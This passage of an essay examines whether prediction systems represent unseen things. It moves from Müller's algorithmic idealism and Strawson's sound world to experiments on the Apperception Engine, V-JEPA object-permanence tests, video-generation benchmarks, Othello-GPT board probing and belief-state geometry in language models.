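If the process only ever produces 1s, for example, the predicted chance of a 0 after n of them is of the order of 1/n for most n. Müller (2026), in *Algorithmic Idealism*, gives the example of a camera that films Times Square continuously and stores the film as bits. If an algorithm can calculate the probabilities that physics assigns to such recordings, the predictions of Solomonoff's method will in the long run agree with those of physics, although the method has no information that the bits represent a square with people in it.

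### What Müller proves

Solomonoff's guarantee is about a predictor that faces some process. Müller instead supposes that algorithmic probability determines which bits the observer gets, and asks what the resulting sequences will look like.

His first result is that regularities tend to last. If a string has had a property at every step so far, and a program can check the property and the string can always go on having it, then the chance of losing it at the next step tends to zero as the string grows. One such property is that the last bit is a 1. A more contrived one is that the last bit is a 1 up to some enormous, patternless number of steps and a 0 after that. Until then, a string of 1s has both properties, although they require different bits afterwards. This puzzle comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Müller answers that simple regularities become reliable sooner than complicated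 ones.

The theorem about the external world is stronger. For every computable process μ, the probability that the observer's chances will converge to those of μ is at least

2^(−K(μ)),

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that makes the computer generate bits as μ does. A process with a 10-bit program therefore has a probability of at least 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program at least about one in a million.

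Müller interprets this as the appearance of an external world. While the program for μ runs, the computer reads random bits, does calculations in its working memory and occasionally prints output. The observer's string consists only of that output. An observer who wanted to predict the next bit would do well to model the whole computation and to think of itself as a small part of it. The computation starts in a simple state, which Müller compares to the Big Bang, and then follows simple rules. What the observer sees needn't be simple, because the process can include randomness. A thousand coin tosses, for example, follow a very simple law, but the results usually can't be described more briefly than by listing them.

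Müller writes that observers will see a world of this kind "with high probability", which is more than the theorem establishes. The theorem gives a minimum probability for each process separately, and these minimums can be tiny. Müller says he doesn't know whether the observer's chances converge to some computable process with a total probability of 1, but he assumes from then on that they do. The theorem also concerns the limit of an endless sequence, so it guarantees nothing about any particular step.

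The predictions also depend on the choice of universal computer. Predictions from different computers agree in the long run, but for a given string, a suitable choice of computer can make the probability of the next bit almost anything between 0 and 1. Müller accepts only predictions that hold for every choice. He compares this to the arrival of quantum theory, when physicists had to accept that nature fixes only the probabilities of some results, and suggests that it may not fix exact probabilities either. This position is consistent, but it means that a theory built on the question "What will I see next?" gives no definite probability at any given moment.

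### Where the tune was

Hero's sequence shows what such a hidden process could and couldn't settle. At least two fairly short programs could generate it.

| | The tune plays on | The tune is worked out on return |
|---|---|---|
| During the gap | The program advances the tune by a note per beat, and may stop it | The program only counts beats |
| When the master-sound returns to 60 | It prints the current note, if there is one | It works out which note is due and makes one random choice about whether to print it |
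| Chance of a note after five missed beats | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| If Hero finds silence | The tune stopped on a particular beat | There is no beat on which it stopped |

The program that lets the tune play on keeps the unheard tune in the computer's working memory, while the other program doesn't keep it at all. Working memory therefore provides the place for unheard sounds that Strawson was looking for. Both programs give every possible sequence of notes the same probability, so listening could never show which one produced Hero's experience. One program may be a few bits shorter, but that seems an odd reason to believe, or to deny, that a tune existed while nobody heard it.

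Müller accepts that different computations can produce the same probabilities, and he compares choosing between them to choosing a coordinate system. He calls the physical universe "merely a useful tool" for predicting what an observer will see. *Algorithmic Idealism* calls the computations behind such worlds "extremely convenient (and hence meaningful) fictions". This view is close to phenomenalism, but Mill started from sensations, whereas Müller sets aside what an observer state feels like. Most of Müller's states don't belong to anything we would recognise as an observer.

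Müller's hidden process has some of what Evans wanted. A program that generates an observer's string must run a world and also pick out where in that world the observer's information is, using what Müller calls a locator function. So one part covers how things are and another covers where the observer is, as in the simple theory of perception. But Evans's causal grounds are missing. For Evans, the lasting properties of a thing explain why people perceive it. For Müller, an observer's present state and the law of algorithmic probability ultimately determine its next state, and a brick is part of a computation that happens to fit the observer's states.

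Müller considers the objection that a person's brain determines their experience. In *Algorithmic Idealism* he replies that two explanations can both be correct. The Great Wall of China exists because people needed protection from nomads, and also because of the initial state of the universe and the laws of physics. But the builders were made of the atoms that physics describes, so those two explanations cannot conflict. Müller thinks that the brain and algorithmic probability can give different predictions in unusual cases, such as when someone is duplicated or dies, and that the prediction from algorithmic probability is then the correct one. In his theory, explaining experience by the brain is therefore more like using a good approximation than identifying an equally basic cause.

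Strawson and Müller also answer different questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, Strawson thought metaphysics should describe the notions people cannot do without and how they are connected. He wanted to know what Hero could think. Müller's theorems are about sequences, and they don't imply that any observer notices the process it appears to belong to. A trained predictor may also work more like the program that only counts beats during the gap. Researchers can investigate this in built systems by checking how they handle objects that pass behind a screen.

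### Objections to algorithmic idealism

An old complaint against idealism, the family of views that put minds or experiences before matter, is that it can't explain why experience looks as if it came from a lawful outside world. Müller replies in *Algorithmic Idealism* that his theory predicts this appearance, whereas physics assumes such a world. The theorem does achieve something, since it starts from a rule about single bits and derives the appearance of a process with many parts that the observer never sees. But the rule favours short programs from the start, and that may need explaining as much as the world's simple laws did. Müller's best answer seems to be that science already relies on induction, the practice of projecting past regularities into the future, and that he is only assuming it works everywhere.

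Realists object that science describes a world that is really there. Müller replies that the world is real but not fundamental. It is hard to see what evidence could decide this. The theory's distinctive predictions concern experiments whose results only one person could learn, such as whether someone whose brain has been scanned will wake up in a computer simulation. An outsider could not check, because the simulated person would report having woken up in either case. Müller hopes that success in ordinary physics would justify trusting the theory in these private cases too. Mere agreement with existing physics is weak support, since a realist's theory agrees with it equally well. Support would be much stronger if the theory predicted some feature of quantum physics that Müller hadn't assumed. He has a preliminary result of this kind, but it requires observers who can forget.

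Forgetting is a problem for the theory in its current form, because a string that only grows contains a record of all the observer's earlier states. Müller agrees that this is unrealistic and is trying to build a version in which observers can lose information and similar theorems still hold.

Another objection is that Müller's observers are passive, because they move from state to state without choosing anything. He replies that no established physical theory has free choice in its equations, and that an observer can still speak of interventions within the world it seems to inhabit, as physicists do when they set up an experiment. This is a fair reply about free will, but it has a strange consequence for causes. The two barometer models differed only in what would happen if someone moved the needle. If nobody ever moved it, and the models agreed about everything else an observer would ever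 see, nothing in Müller's theory would make one true and the other false.

### More than one hearer

A theory that starts from one observer's states can be accused of solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. Müller answers with another theorem. Suppose that an observer called Alice seems to live in a computable world that contains someone she calls Bob. Her world gives a probability to everything that might happen to the Bob she sees. Algorithmic probability determines how likely Bob himself is to have each possible next experience, and the theory does not assume that these probabilities agree. Müller proves that they converge as Bob's string grows, with probability 1 according to Alice's world. The proof requires that Bob never forgets anything and never stops acquiring new bits. Under those conditions, Alice and Bob share a world in the sense that both should expect the same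 things to happen to him.

The two can differ when Bob's string is too simple or when somebody interferes with the world he seems to be in. In an example from *Algorithmic Idealism*, someone running a simulation places a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside the house of a simulated being called Charlie. The Charlie on the screen will be astonished. But what Charlie herself is likely to experience next depends only on her state before the rabbit appeared, and nothing in that state suggested a rabbit, so she will probably go on experiencing a world without one. Müller accepts this as a counterintuitive but consistent prediction, though many people would take it as a reason to reject the theory.

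A second hearer also complicates the program that does nothing during the gap. In the sound world as Santarcangelo and Terrone extend it, hearers have voices, and some of the sounds they make last as echoes that can serve as records. Suppose another hearer stays at 60 while Hero is away and leaves an echo that gives the beat on which the tune stopped. The program could still pick a beat at random when Hero first hears the echo, but it would then have to store that beat and make every later report and echo agree with it. With enough hearers and records, these additions would probably make it longer than the program in which the tune plays on.

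A phenomenalist can accept this and still regard the unheard notes as part of a convenient calculation. But they would have to treat the tune as having stopped on a definite beat, since anyone at 60 would have noticed the stop and every record confirms it. It is then hard to say what they would still be denying about the tune.

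## Objects behind a screen, in the Apperception Engine and in video predictors

A predictor can cope with a gap in Hero's tune without keeping the tune anywhere inside itself. Its designers could rule this out by letting it explain its input only in terms of things that last. *Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes such a program, the Apperception Engine. (Richard Evans, who led the work, is not the Gareth Evans who replied to Strawson.) The name comes from Kant, and to "apperceive" something here means to fit it into a larger, coherent whole.

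Evans and colleagues hold that predicting sensor readings is only part of making sense of them. They think making sense of a sequence means interpreting it as coming from a world of persistent objects whose properties change according to general laws. They argue that a network may sort photographs of cats and dogs almost perfectly and still not know that no animal is both, or that cats and dogs are lasting things in space.

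### What the program searches for

The program receives readings such as "sensor a is on at step 1" and searches for a theory that explains them. A theory lists objects, which may include objects that no sensor detects, and concepts (properties and relations). Its initial conditions are the facts at the first step. Static rules add further facts at the same step, and causal rules produce facts at the next one. Constraints exclude combinations of facts, for example by requiring every sensor to be either on or off but not both.

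The program can use the initial conditions and the rules to work out a complete state for every later step. A fact stays true from one step to the next unless something incompatible with it becomes true. The theory explains the readings if they all occur in the states it generates.

Evans and colleagues also require the theory to meet four conditions of unity.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
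| Spatial unity | At every step, a chain of relations connects any two objects |
| Conceptual unity | Every concept appears in some constraint, such as "on or off, but not both" |
| Static unity | The facts at each step satisfy all the constraints and static rules |
| Temporal unity | Causal rules connect each state to the next |

The relations in the first condition don't have to be spatial; "is part of" also qualifies. The fourth condition follows Kant's argument that only a causal rule can fix the order of events. Every theory in the program's language meets this condition automatically, so the program checks only the other three. Among the theories that pass, it searches for the one with the fewest initial facts, rule conditions and rule conclusions in total.

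### A sequence with a hidden object

Suppose two sensors, a and b, give the readings in the first two rows below, and the readings for step 7 are missing.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | on | off | on | on | off | on | ? |
| b | on | on | off | on | on | off | ? |
| c (hidden) | off | on | on | off | on | on | off |

One theory adds a third cell, c, which no sensor reports, and arranges the three in a ring, with b to the right of a, c to the right of b, and a to the right of c. Under its two causal rules, if a cell is on, the cell to its right will be on at the next step, and if a cell is off, the cell to its right will be off. If c is off at step 1, then at step 2 a copies c and goes off, b copies a and stays on, and c copies b and comes on. Repeating these updates reproduces all the readings and predicts that a and b will both be on at step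 7.

This theory meets the conditions of unity. The ring connects all the cells. Each concept appears in one of two constraints, that a cell is either on or off and that it has exactly one right-hand neighbour. Every state satisfies both constraints.

A rival theory leaves out c and instead has each sensor run through three hidden phases, on for the first two and off for the third, with a starting one phase ahead of b. This gives the same readings as the ring for ever, just as two different programs could produce everything that Hero hears. The ring scores 12 on the cost measure, with six initial facts and two rules of three parts each, while the rival scores 16, with four initial facts and six rules of two parts each. The program would therefore choose the ring, which includes the hidden object. But the measure counts only facts and rules, not the objects or concepts they mention, and Evans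 and colleagues acknowledge that there are other ways to measure cost. Saving four parts seems no better a reason to believe in c than saving a few bits was to believe in an unheard tune.

Evans and colleagues prove that every acceptable sequence has some theory that meets all the conditions of unity, so these conditions do little to narrow the choice of theory. The theory in their proof gives each sensor a new property at every step and ties all the sensors to a single "world" object. It explains nothing, and the program avoids it only by selecting shorter theories.

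### How well the program did

Evans and colleagues tested the program on five types of task. In each task it received a single sequence of less than 300 bits with some readings withheld, and it had to get every withheld reading right.

| Type of task | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata (rings of 11 cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule) | 256 | 97.3% |
| Drum rhythms and nursery tunes | 30 | 73.3% |
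| Letter series like those in intelligence tests | 30 | 76.7% |
| Binding (light and touch sensors attached to the same cells) | 20 | 85.0% |
| Occlusion (moving objects that hide one another) | 20 | 90.0% |

Some of the theories the Apperception Engine found are impressive. Its input did not specify which cells of an automaton were neighbours, so it had to construct that relation. One letter series begins b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b, b, d. The program explained this with three hidden cells that the sensor visits in turn. Two always hold b, and the third advances one letter through the alphabet at each visit.

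In the occlusion tasks, objects move along the rows of a grid at different speeds, and an eye at the bottom of each column sees only the nearest object above it. The program received the positions of the visible objects and had to fill in those of the hidden ones. It solved 18 of the 20 tasks and ran out of time or memory on the other two.

The Apperception Engine had to discover how each object moved, but not that hidden objects persist. Evans and colleagues prove that any object in the input must have some property in every state of the theory, so the program cannot treat an object as ceasing to exist when it passes out of view. Its input also gave the positions of objects, rather than the patches of colour a camera would supply.

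For comparison, Evans and colleagues trained two small neural networks in 2019, one of them with a memory for earlier steps. Both scored poorly, which Evans and colleagues attributed to a shortage of data, since each network learned only from the sequence it had to complete. They limited the data to be fair to their program, which also saw one sequence at a time, but this makes the scores a poor guide to what networks can learn from large amounts of data.

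They also removed parts of the program to see which ones mattered.

| | Automata | Rhythms and tunes | Letter series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 97.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Without conceptual unity | 5.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Without spatial unity | 95.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Without the search for the lowest cost | 96.7% | 56.6% | 73.3% |

There are no results for removing static unity, and nobody could remove temporal unity without changing the language in which the program writes its theories. Removing conceptual unity causes a collapse because, if no constraint makes "on" incompatible with "off", a sensor that goes off also remains on, and facts accumulate until the states carry no information. So the program needs exclusions to represent change, but this is partly because its design makes persistence the default.

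Without the spatial unity condition, the program solved four fewer automata tasks and one fewer letter series. Evans and colleagues say they had assumed the condition was useful "in deference to Kant", and note that some philosophers, including Strawson, have questioned whether it is necessary. On this evidence, Strawson's doubt looks reasonable.

### Surprise at impossible events

The Apperception Engine can't yet handle noisy readings or laws that involve chance, and its search becomes unmanageable as problems grow. Video predictors, by contrast, learn from large amounts of ordinary video without having objects built in.

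One of them is Meta's V-JEPA, in which an encoder turns patches of video into lists of numbers and a predictor estimates the encoder's output for hidden patches. During training, the hidden patches cover large areas of the picture throughout a clip. V-JEPA is not quite a next-state predictor, because it gives no probabilities and learns from what comes after a moment as well as what comes before. But researchers can make it predict forwards by giving it only the first few frames of a clip, and then compare its estimates with the encoder's output for the rest.

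Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA in this way, using a method from research on infants called violation of expectation. They presented pairs of videos that matched except that something impossible happened in one, as when a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. They measured "surprise" as the size of the prediction error,

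S = ‖predicted representation − observed representation‖₁,

which adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. V-JEPA got a pair right if its surprise was greater for the impossible video, so guessing would give 50%.

It scored 98% on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, which both use computer-generated scenes, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real film. Garrido and colleagues also tested 20 untrained networks of the same design, because the two videos in a pair may differ in superficial ways that reveal the answer. This was sensible, since the untrained networks averaged 58% on a GRASP test of whether objects need support.

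The test of object permanence, the principle that objects continue to exist when hidden, compared the untrained networks with five trained copies of a smaller V-JEPA.

| Object permanence | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |

VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models that accept video. All three models are now old. V-JEPA itself showed no significant advantage over untrained networks on collisions or on solidity, the principle that objects can't pass through each other.

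Some psychologists hold that infants are born with systems for representing objects, called core knowledge. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can learn intuitive physics without such innate systems, and even a model trained on 128 hours of video scored above chance. If they are right, V-JEPA learned from video something like the object persistence that Evans and colleagues built into their program.

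Its scores are its best case, however, because Garrido and colleagues gave it whatever number of frames worked best on each test. The result also didn't carry over well to harder scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested models on permanence and related principles in more complex virtual settings. Most performed at chance, while people were almost perfect.

### Generating the next five seconds

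Producing the right continuation of a video is harder than preferring a possible video to an impossible one. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested video generators on this harder task with a benchmark called Physics-IQ. They filmed 66 physical experiments, each twice from three angles. In one, a rubber duck in the middle of a row of falling dominoes interrupts the chain. A generator receives either a single frame or up to three seconds of film, usually with a caption, and must produce the next five seconds.

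The score combines measures of where, when and how much movement happens, and of how closely the pixels match. A score of 100% means the generated video is as close to the real one as a second take of the same experiment is. The best generator scored 29.5%, and how realistic a generator's videos looked was unrelated to its score. The generators tested were from 2024 and included the first version of Sora.

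Motamed and colleagues describe the argument that a system can't predict the next frame without some grasp of how things move and fall. They also describe the opposing argument, that a system which only watches can't separate causes from correlations and can make convincing videos by reproducing common patterns. The low scores favour the opposing argument, but they note that the generators did solve some of the tests.

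Later work showed that some of the difficulty lay in the benchmark. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that 35% of the captions were unclear, some so inaccurate that no generator could have produced the right video. About 30% of the reference videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. Correcting these faults and the scoring considerably changed the ranking of six newer generators, including Sora 2. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.46, where 1 would mean the same order. Captions can also make a generator look better than it is. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple in a generated video may fall only because the prompt described the fall.

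Kang and colleagues studied video generation in terms of physical laws, and Garrido and colleagues cite their work among the evidence that physical understanding remains difficult even for leading models. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that generators capture regularities such as objects falling downwards but don't enforce physical laws as strict constraints. Strict enforcement seems too much to ask. A predictor that gave a floating brick a probability of one in a billion would not be enforcing the law of gravity, but it would have learned something about how bricks behave.

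A bad video doesn't prove that the generator lacks a good model of the scene. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) observes that one system may track the state of a scene well but render it badly, while another may produce realistic video but lose track of whatever is out of sight. To tell these systems apart, researchers have to find out what each one retains about a hidden object.

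### A ball out of sight

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, did this for V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA. They made clips of a ball moving along a row. From a chosen moment on, they removed the ball's path from the input but left the rest of the picture, and the predictor filled in the missing part. They compared its output with the encoder's output for two complete videos, one in which the ball carried on and one in which it vanished. They counted how often the prediction was closer to the output for the first video.

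For one version of the model, this happened in 92% of 60 scenes at the moment the ball disappeared from the input, and in none about a quarter of a second later. Two other sizes of the model also lost the ball almost at once. They kept a stationary ball somewhat better, in 13% to 41% of scenes on average, but a program that copied the last view would have kept it in at least 97%.

The model did not lose the ball completely, since its prediction still differed slightly from the one it made when there had never been a ball. The result also depends on how the ball is hidden. These clips hid it by removing input, not by placing a screen in front of it. When Xie and Alanwar also removed 90% of the remaining picture, as in the model's training, one version kept the ball for 1.1 seconds.

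They therefore tried a visible box that closed over the ball, moved along and opened again. For three and a half seconds, a probe could tell from the encoder's output for the closed box whether the ball was inside, with 91% to 100% accuracy. But when the box opened, the predictor's output was closer to the video with the ball than to the one without it in at most 5% of scenes. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so it isn't carrying a memory of the ball forward in time. The predictor had access to the same clip, but barely used the information. Shai and colleagues had left open the possibility that their own network also contained information it barely used.

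The version of V-JEPA 2 that lost the ball within a quarter of a second scored 84.2% on IntPhys, whose tests include object permanence. Xie and Alanwar then trained its predictor further on simple artificial scenes.

| Extra training | IntPhys score |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| Balls that go into boxes | 93.3% |
| Moving objects, without boxes | 94.3% |
| Objects that never move | 93.8% |
| Objects that jump to a random place in every frame | 88.7% |

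Even training on objects that don't persist raised the IntPhys score. A model's score could also fall as it learned to track a hidden object. Xie and Alanwar added coins to film of real hands closing and trained a model on it until the model predicted a coin in a hand that had closed over one, but not in a hand from which someone had first removed the coin. The model's IntPhys score fell to about 30%, well below chance. The ranking of some results changed with the scoring rule, but a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a model keeps track of hidden objects.

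Training with boxes taught V-JEPA 2 to predict the ball in the box every time. But the model also kept filling a hidden region with a ball for over a second even when the end of the clip showed that the ball was gone. It seems to have learned to add balls to hidden regions rather than to track where this ball went.

Xie and Alanwar also tested a true next-state predictor, Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict1-4B, which divides video into tokens and predicts each from the ones before. They compared the probability it gave to a ball when the box opened with the probability it gave in a control clip, where a ball had left the picture just as the box closed. The probability was higher than in the control in 87% of scenes if the box had stayed still for about two seconds, but in only 23% if the box had moved. This showed that when the box moved, the model predicted a ball somewhere in the scene but didn't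 connect it with the box. The model had seemed to show memory in the moving-box scenes when they were compared with scenes where the box had never held a ball.

This difference matters to whether the model can be credited with representing objects that persist. A model could pass the stationary-box test by remembering that a certain part of the picture contains a ball. To pass the moving-box test, it has to track the ball to a place where it has never seen the ball.

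### From surprise to the idea of a lasting thing

V-JEPA's prediction error rises when a ball fails to come out from behind a screen, but the rise may come from some other part of the picture, so it doesn't by itself show that V-JEPA expected the ball to go on existing. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible and measured the error only there. A V-JEPA model trained on video from cameras worn by young children got about 80% of one set of continuity tests right when the error was measured over the whole picture, but 54% when it was measured only in the marked patches. With the same change, a much larger model's score rose slightly, from 68% to 73%. The concern about other parts of the picture therefore applies to some models and not to others. Xie and Alanwar found a similar problem using film of magic tricks in which an object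 vanishes from a closed hand. V-JEPA 2's error followed the amount of motion, not the moments that viewers had rated as surprising.

A system can show surprise, meaning high prediction error, at the right moment without having the idea of a lasting object. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that another predictor's surprise rises when an object suddenly jumps to a random position. A system could register such a jump merely by predicting that each frame will resemble the last. If the object passed behind a screen, the system would need a slightly better rule, such as "when a ball goes in on the left, a ball comes out on the right twelve frames later". With this rule, its surprise would rise at exactly the right moment if no ball came out, although the rule doesn't mention a ball behind the screen.

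The rule would fail if somebody lifted the screen after six frames, or slid it away with the ball still behind it. A theory that gives the ball a position at every step covers these cases and many others, such as a second ball rolling behind the same screen. The best evidence that a system has the idea of a lasting thing would therefore be success on a wide range of such tests, if a single record of the ball's position would explain all the successes. V-JEPA does poorly on solidity, which counts against it. If it doesn't predict that one object will block another, then whatever it represents behind the screen is not the "space-occupying stuff" that Gareth Evans thought unperceived things must be made of.

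Psychologists face the same problem with infants. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman reported evidence of object permanence at five months. Researchers in such experiments usually infer surprise from how long infants look at each scene. But an infant might look longer at the impossible scene because it contains more movement or is otherwise more attractive, much as V-JEPA 2's error followed motion in the magic tricks. Garrido and colleagues note that experimenters reduce this risk by first letting infants get used to similar scenes.

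Total looking time can hide detail, as can error averaged over a whole video. Xu and Cai cite Yeung, Denison and Johnson (2016), in which infants' looking at particular regions showed that they were sensitive to unexpected events, although their total looking time did not. They also cite Sirois and Jackson (2012), who tracked infants' pupils from moment to moment in an object permanence test and found changes that an average would have concealed.

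Researchers know more about surprise in a predictor than in an infant. They can calculate the predictor's error, so the only doubt is about what produced it, whereas with an infant they must first establish that longer looking means surprise. They can also examine what the predictor does with the hidden region, as Xie and Alanwar did, but nobody can yet run that test on a five-month-old. Infants, however, grow into children who reach behind the screen and pull out the toy. V-JEPA can't reach for anything, and Garrido and colleagues list this among its limits, since it predicts "only as an observer". Anyone who took looking times alone as proof that infants believe in hidden objects would have had to say the same of V-JEPA after its 98% score, and Xie and Alanwar's results show how risky that would have been.

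## Othello-GPT and whether a predictor of moves represents a board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello to predict the next move. The network, which they called Othello-GPT, had to keep track of a board that it never received as input.

Two people play Othello on an 8-by-8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the middle. A player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs. The discs in between then change colour. For example, Black can open with C5 if there is a white disc on D5 and a black disc on E5. The disc on D5 then turns black, although the list of moves contains only "C5". One move can flip discs in several directions, so working out the board from a list of moves takes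 some computation.

The network received each of the 60 playable squares as a separate symbol, with no information about which squares were neighbours. It trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so there was no strategy to learn. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

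### Reading the board from the network's activity

Li and colleagues then trained probes to estimate from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers for each label and picks the label with the highest total. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so for probes of an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a linear form.

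In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
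| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

If the network stores +1 for a square that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", then +1 means black on Black's turns and white on White's turns. A linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its reading after every move, which a fixed weighted sum can't do, though a nonlinear probe can. The score of 75% fits this explanation. About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 76%.

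The same network seemed to lack a linear representation of the board until researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Nanda and colleagues cite this as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are the obvious categories for someone looking at the board, but the rules are the same for both players, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful for working out legal moves. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other, so the information was there under either set. But the choice of labels affected whether the representation counted as simple, and some arguments for crediting the network with a board rely on that simplicity.

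### Editing the board

A probe can find information that a network barely uses, as happened with V-JEPA 2 and the ball in the closed box. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted Othello-GPT's activity until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, then let the network finish its prediction. They compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The average was 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it.

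"Emergent World Representations" also reports tests on boards that no legal game could produce, so the network's training could not have included a game that led to one. The errors still fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This suggests that the network applies something like the rule about discs in between to whatever board it represents, even when the list of moves implies a different one.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply, by adding a fixed pattern for "mine" or "yours" to the activity at each layer. This reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the pattern for "empty" erased a disc, with 0.02 errors.

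The success of these edits doesn't depend on the labels as the linear probe's did, because on any turn, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. Two teams using different labels and editing methods changed the predictions almost equally well. This is much better evidence than the probes alone that the board has a role in the network and isn't only a convenient description of it.

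However, the network doesn't always seem to need the whole board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a rougher rule may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms for finding legal moves, only some of which use the full board.

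In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard looked for representations of the board in a range of other language models and found that these representations were similar across model designs.

### Which histories a predictor must keep apart

Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of research on the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, gives an exact account of what a perfect predictor has to remember. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent if

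p(future | h) = p(future | h′)

for every possible future, however long. A perfect predictor can treat equivalent histories as the same, but must be able to tell the others apart. The theory calls each group of equivalent histories a causal state.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a counter that starts on the first of five squares in a row. At each step it moves left, stays or moves right, choosing at random among the moves that keep it on the row. The histories "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end on square 3, so they are equivalent. On squares 2, 3 and 4, each of the three moves has a probability of 1/3, so the prediction for the next move is the same on all three squares. But the counter has a 1/9 chance of moving left twice in a row from square 3, and no chance of doing so from square 2. There are therefore five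 causal states, one for each square, but only three different predictions for the next move.

The term "causal states" is misleading, and "predictive states" would be better, because the states are defined only by the probabilities of what follows what. The two barometer models have the same three causal states (someone has just seen a low reading, someone has just seen a high one, or the night is over and the next reading is due), even though they give different predictions of what would happen if somebody pushed the needle down.

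According to Shai and colleagues, an Othello board determines the probabilities of all later moves, so a perfect predictor's states should correspond to boards. Each board does seem to correspond to one state, but several boards can share it. If every square in a disc's row, column and diagonals is full, no later move can flip that disc or use it to enclose another, so its colour doesn't affect which moves are legal. In games of random moves, two boards that differ only in that disc's colour therefore give all later moves the same probabilities and belong to the same causal state. All full boards belong to one causal state, regardless of who won.

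A perfect predictor of legal moves therefore needs less than the full board, and usually needs less of it as the game goes on. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make the general point that a model will not learn a distinction that never improves its predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate towards the end of the game. They offered other explanations, but the model's decreasing need for the full board may be one of the reasons.

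### Belief states in larger models

If a network's inputs leave the state of its source uncertain, the theory predicts that the network will contain a representation of its belief states, like the fractal that Shai and colleagues found. The belief states an observer keeps returning to correspond to the causal states of the process.

This doesn't mean that every good predictor must contain such a picture. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward only a running summary. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem which implies that, for the best possible predictions, this summary must contain everything in the past that bears on the future. The theorem doesn't settle what a transformer has to store, and the representation doesn't have to be linear. Shai and colleagues report that Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it perfectly predicted the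 source with two random bits, without any linear representation of the belief states. So when they found one in their own networks, they learned something about what training tends to produce. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* adds a training objective that pushes a transformer to form belief states.

Later papers extend the theory. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) notes that histories with nearby belief states must lead to similar predictions, so the distances in such a picture are meaningful. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applies the theory to several agents that exchange information.

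Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested whether six ordinary language models, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, form belief states and use them. They didn't train the models on the task, but only gave them 20,000 letters from one of 40 artificial sources with hidden states. Most of the sources were newly designed. The models' predictions typically improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes could recover the belief states of an ideal observer, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and the source.

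Balcells and colleagues then replaced part of the activity at the last ten letters with the pattern for a different belief state, and the models' predictions shifted to those the new state implied. When they inserted a randomly chosen belief state instead, as a control, the predictions didn't move towards those implied by the intended state.

This makes it much more likely that language models use what the probes find. But a belief state includes the probabilities of the next letter, and the edits could have their effect by changing only those. Balcells and colleagues therefore tested edits that left the next-letter probabilities unchanged. They detected effects in later layers, but couldn't establish whether the edits influenced predictions further ahead. In the row of five squares, this would be like showing that a model uses the difference between square 1 and square 2, without showing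 that it uses the difference between square 2 and square 3.
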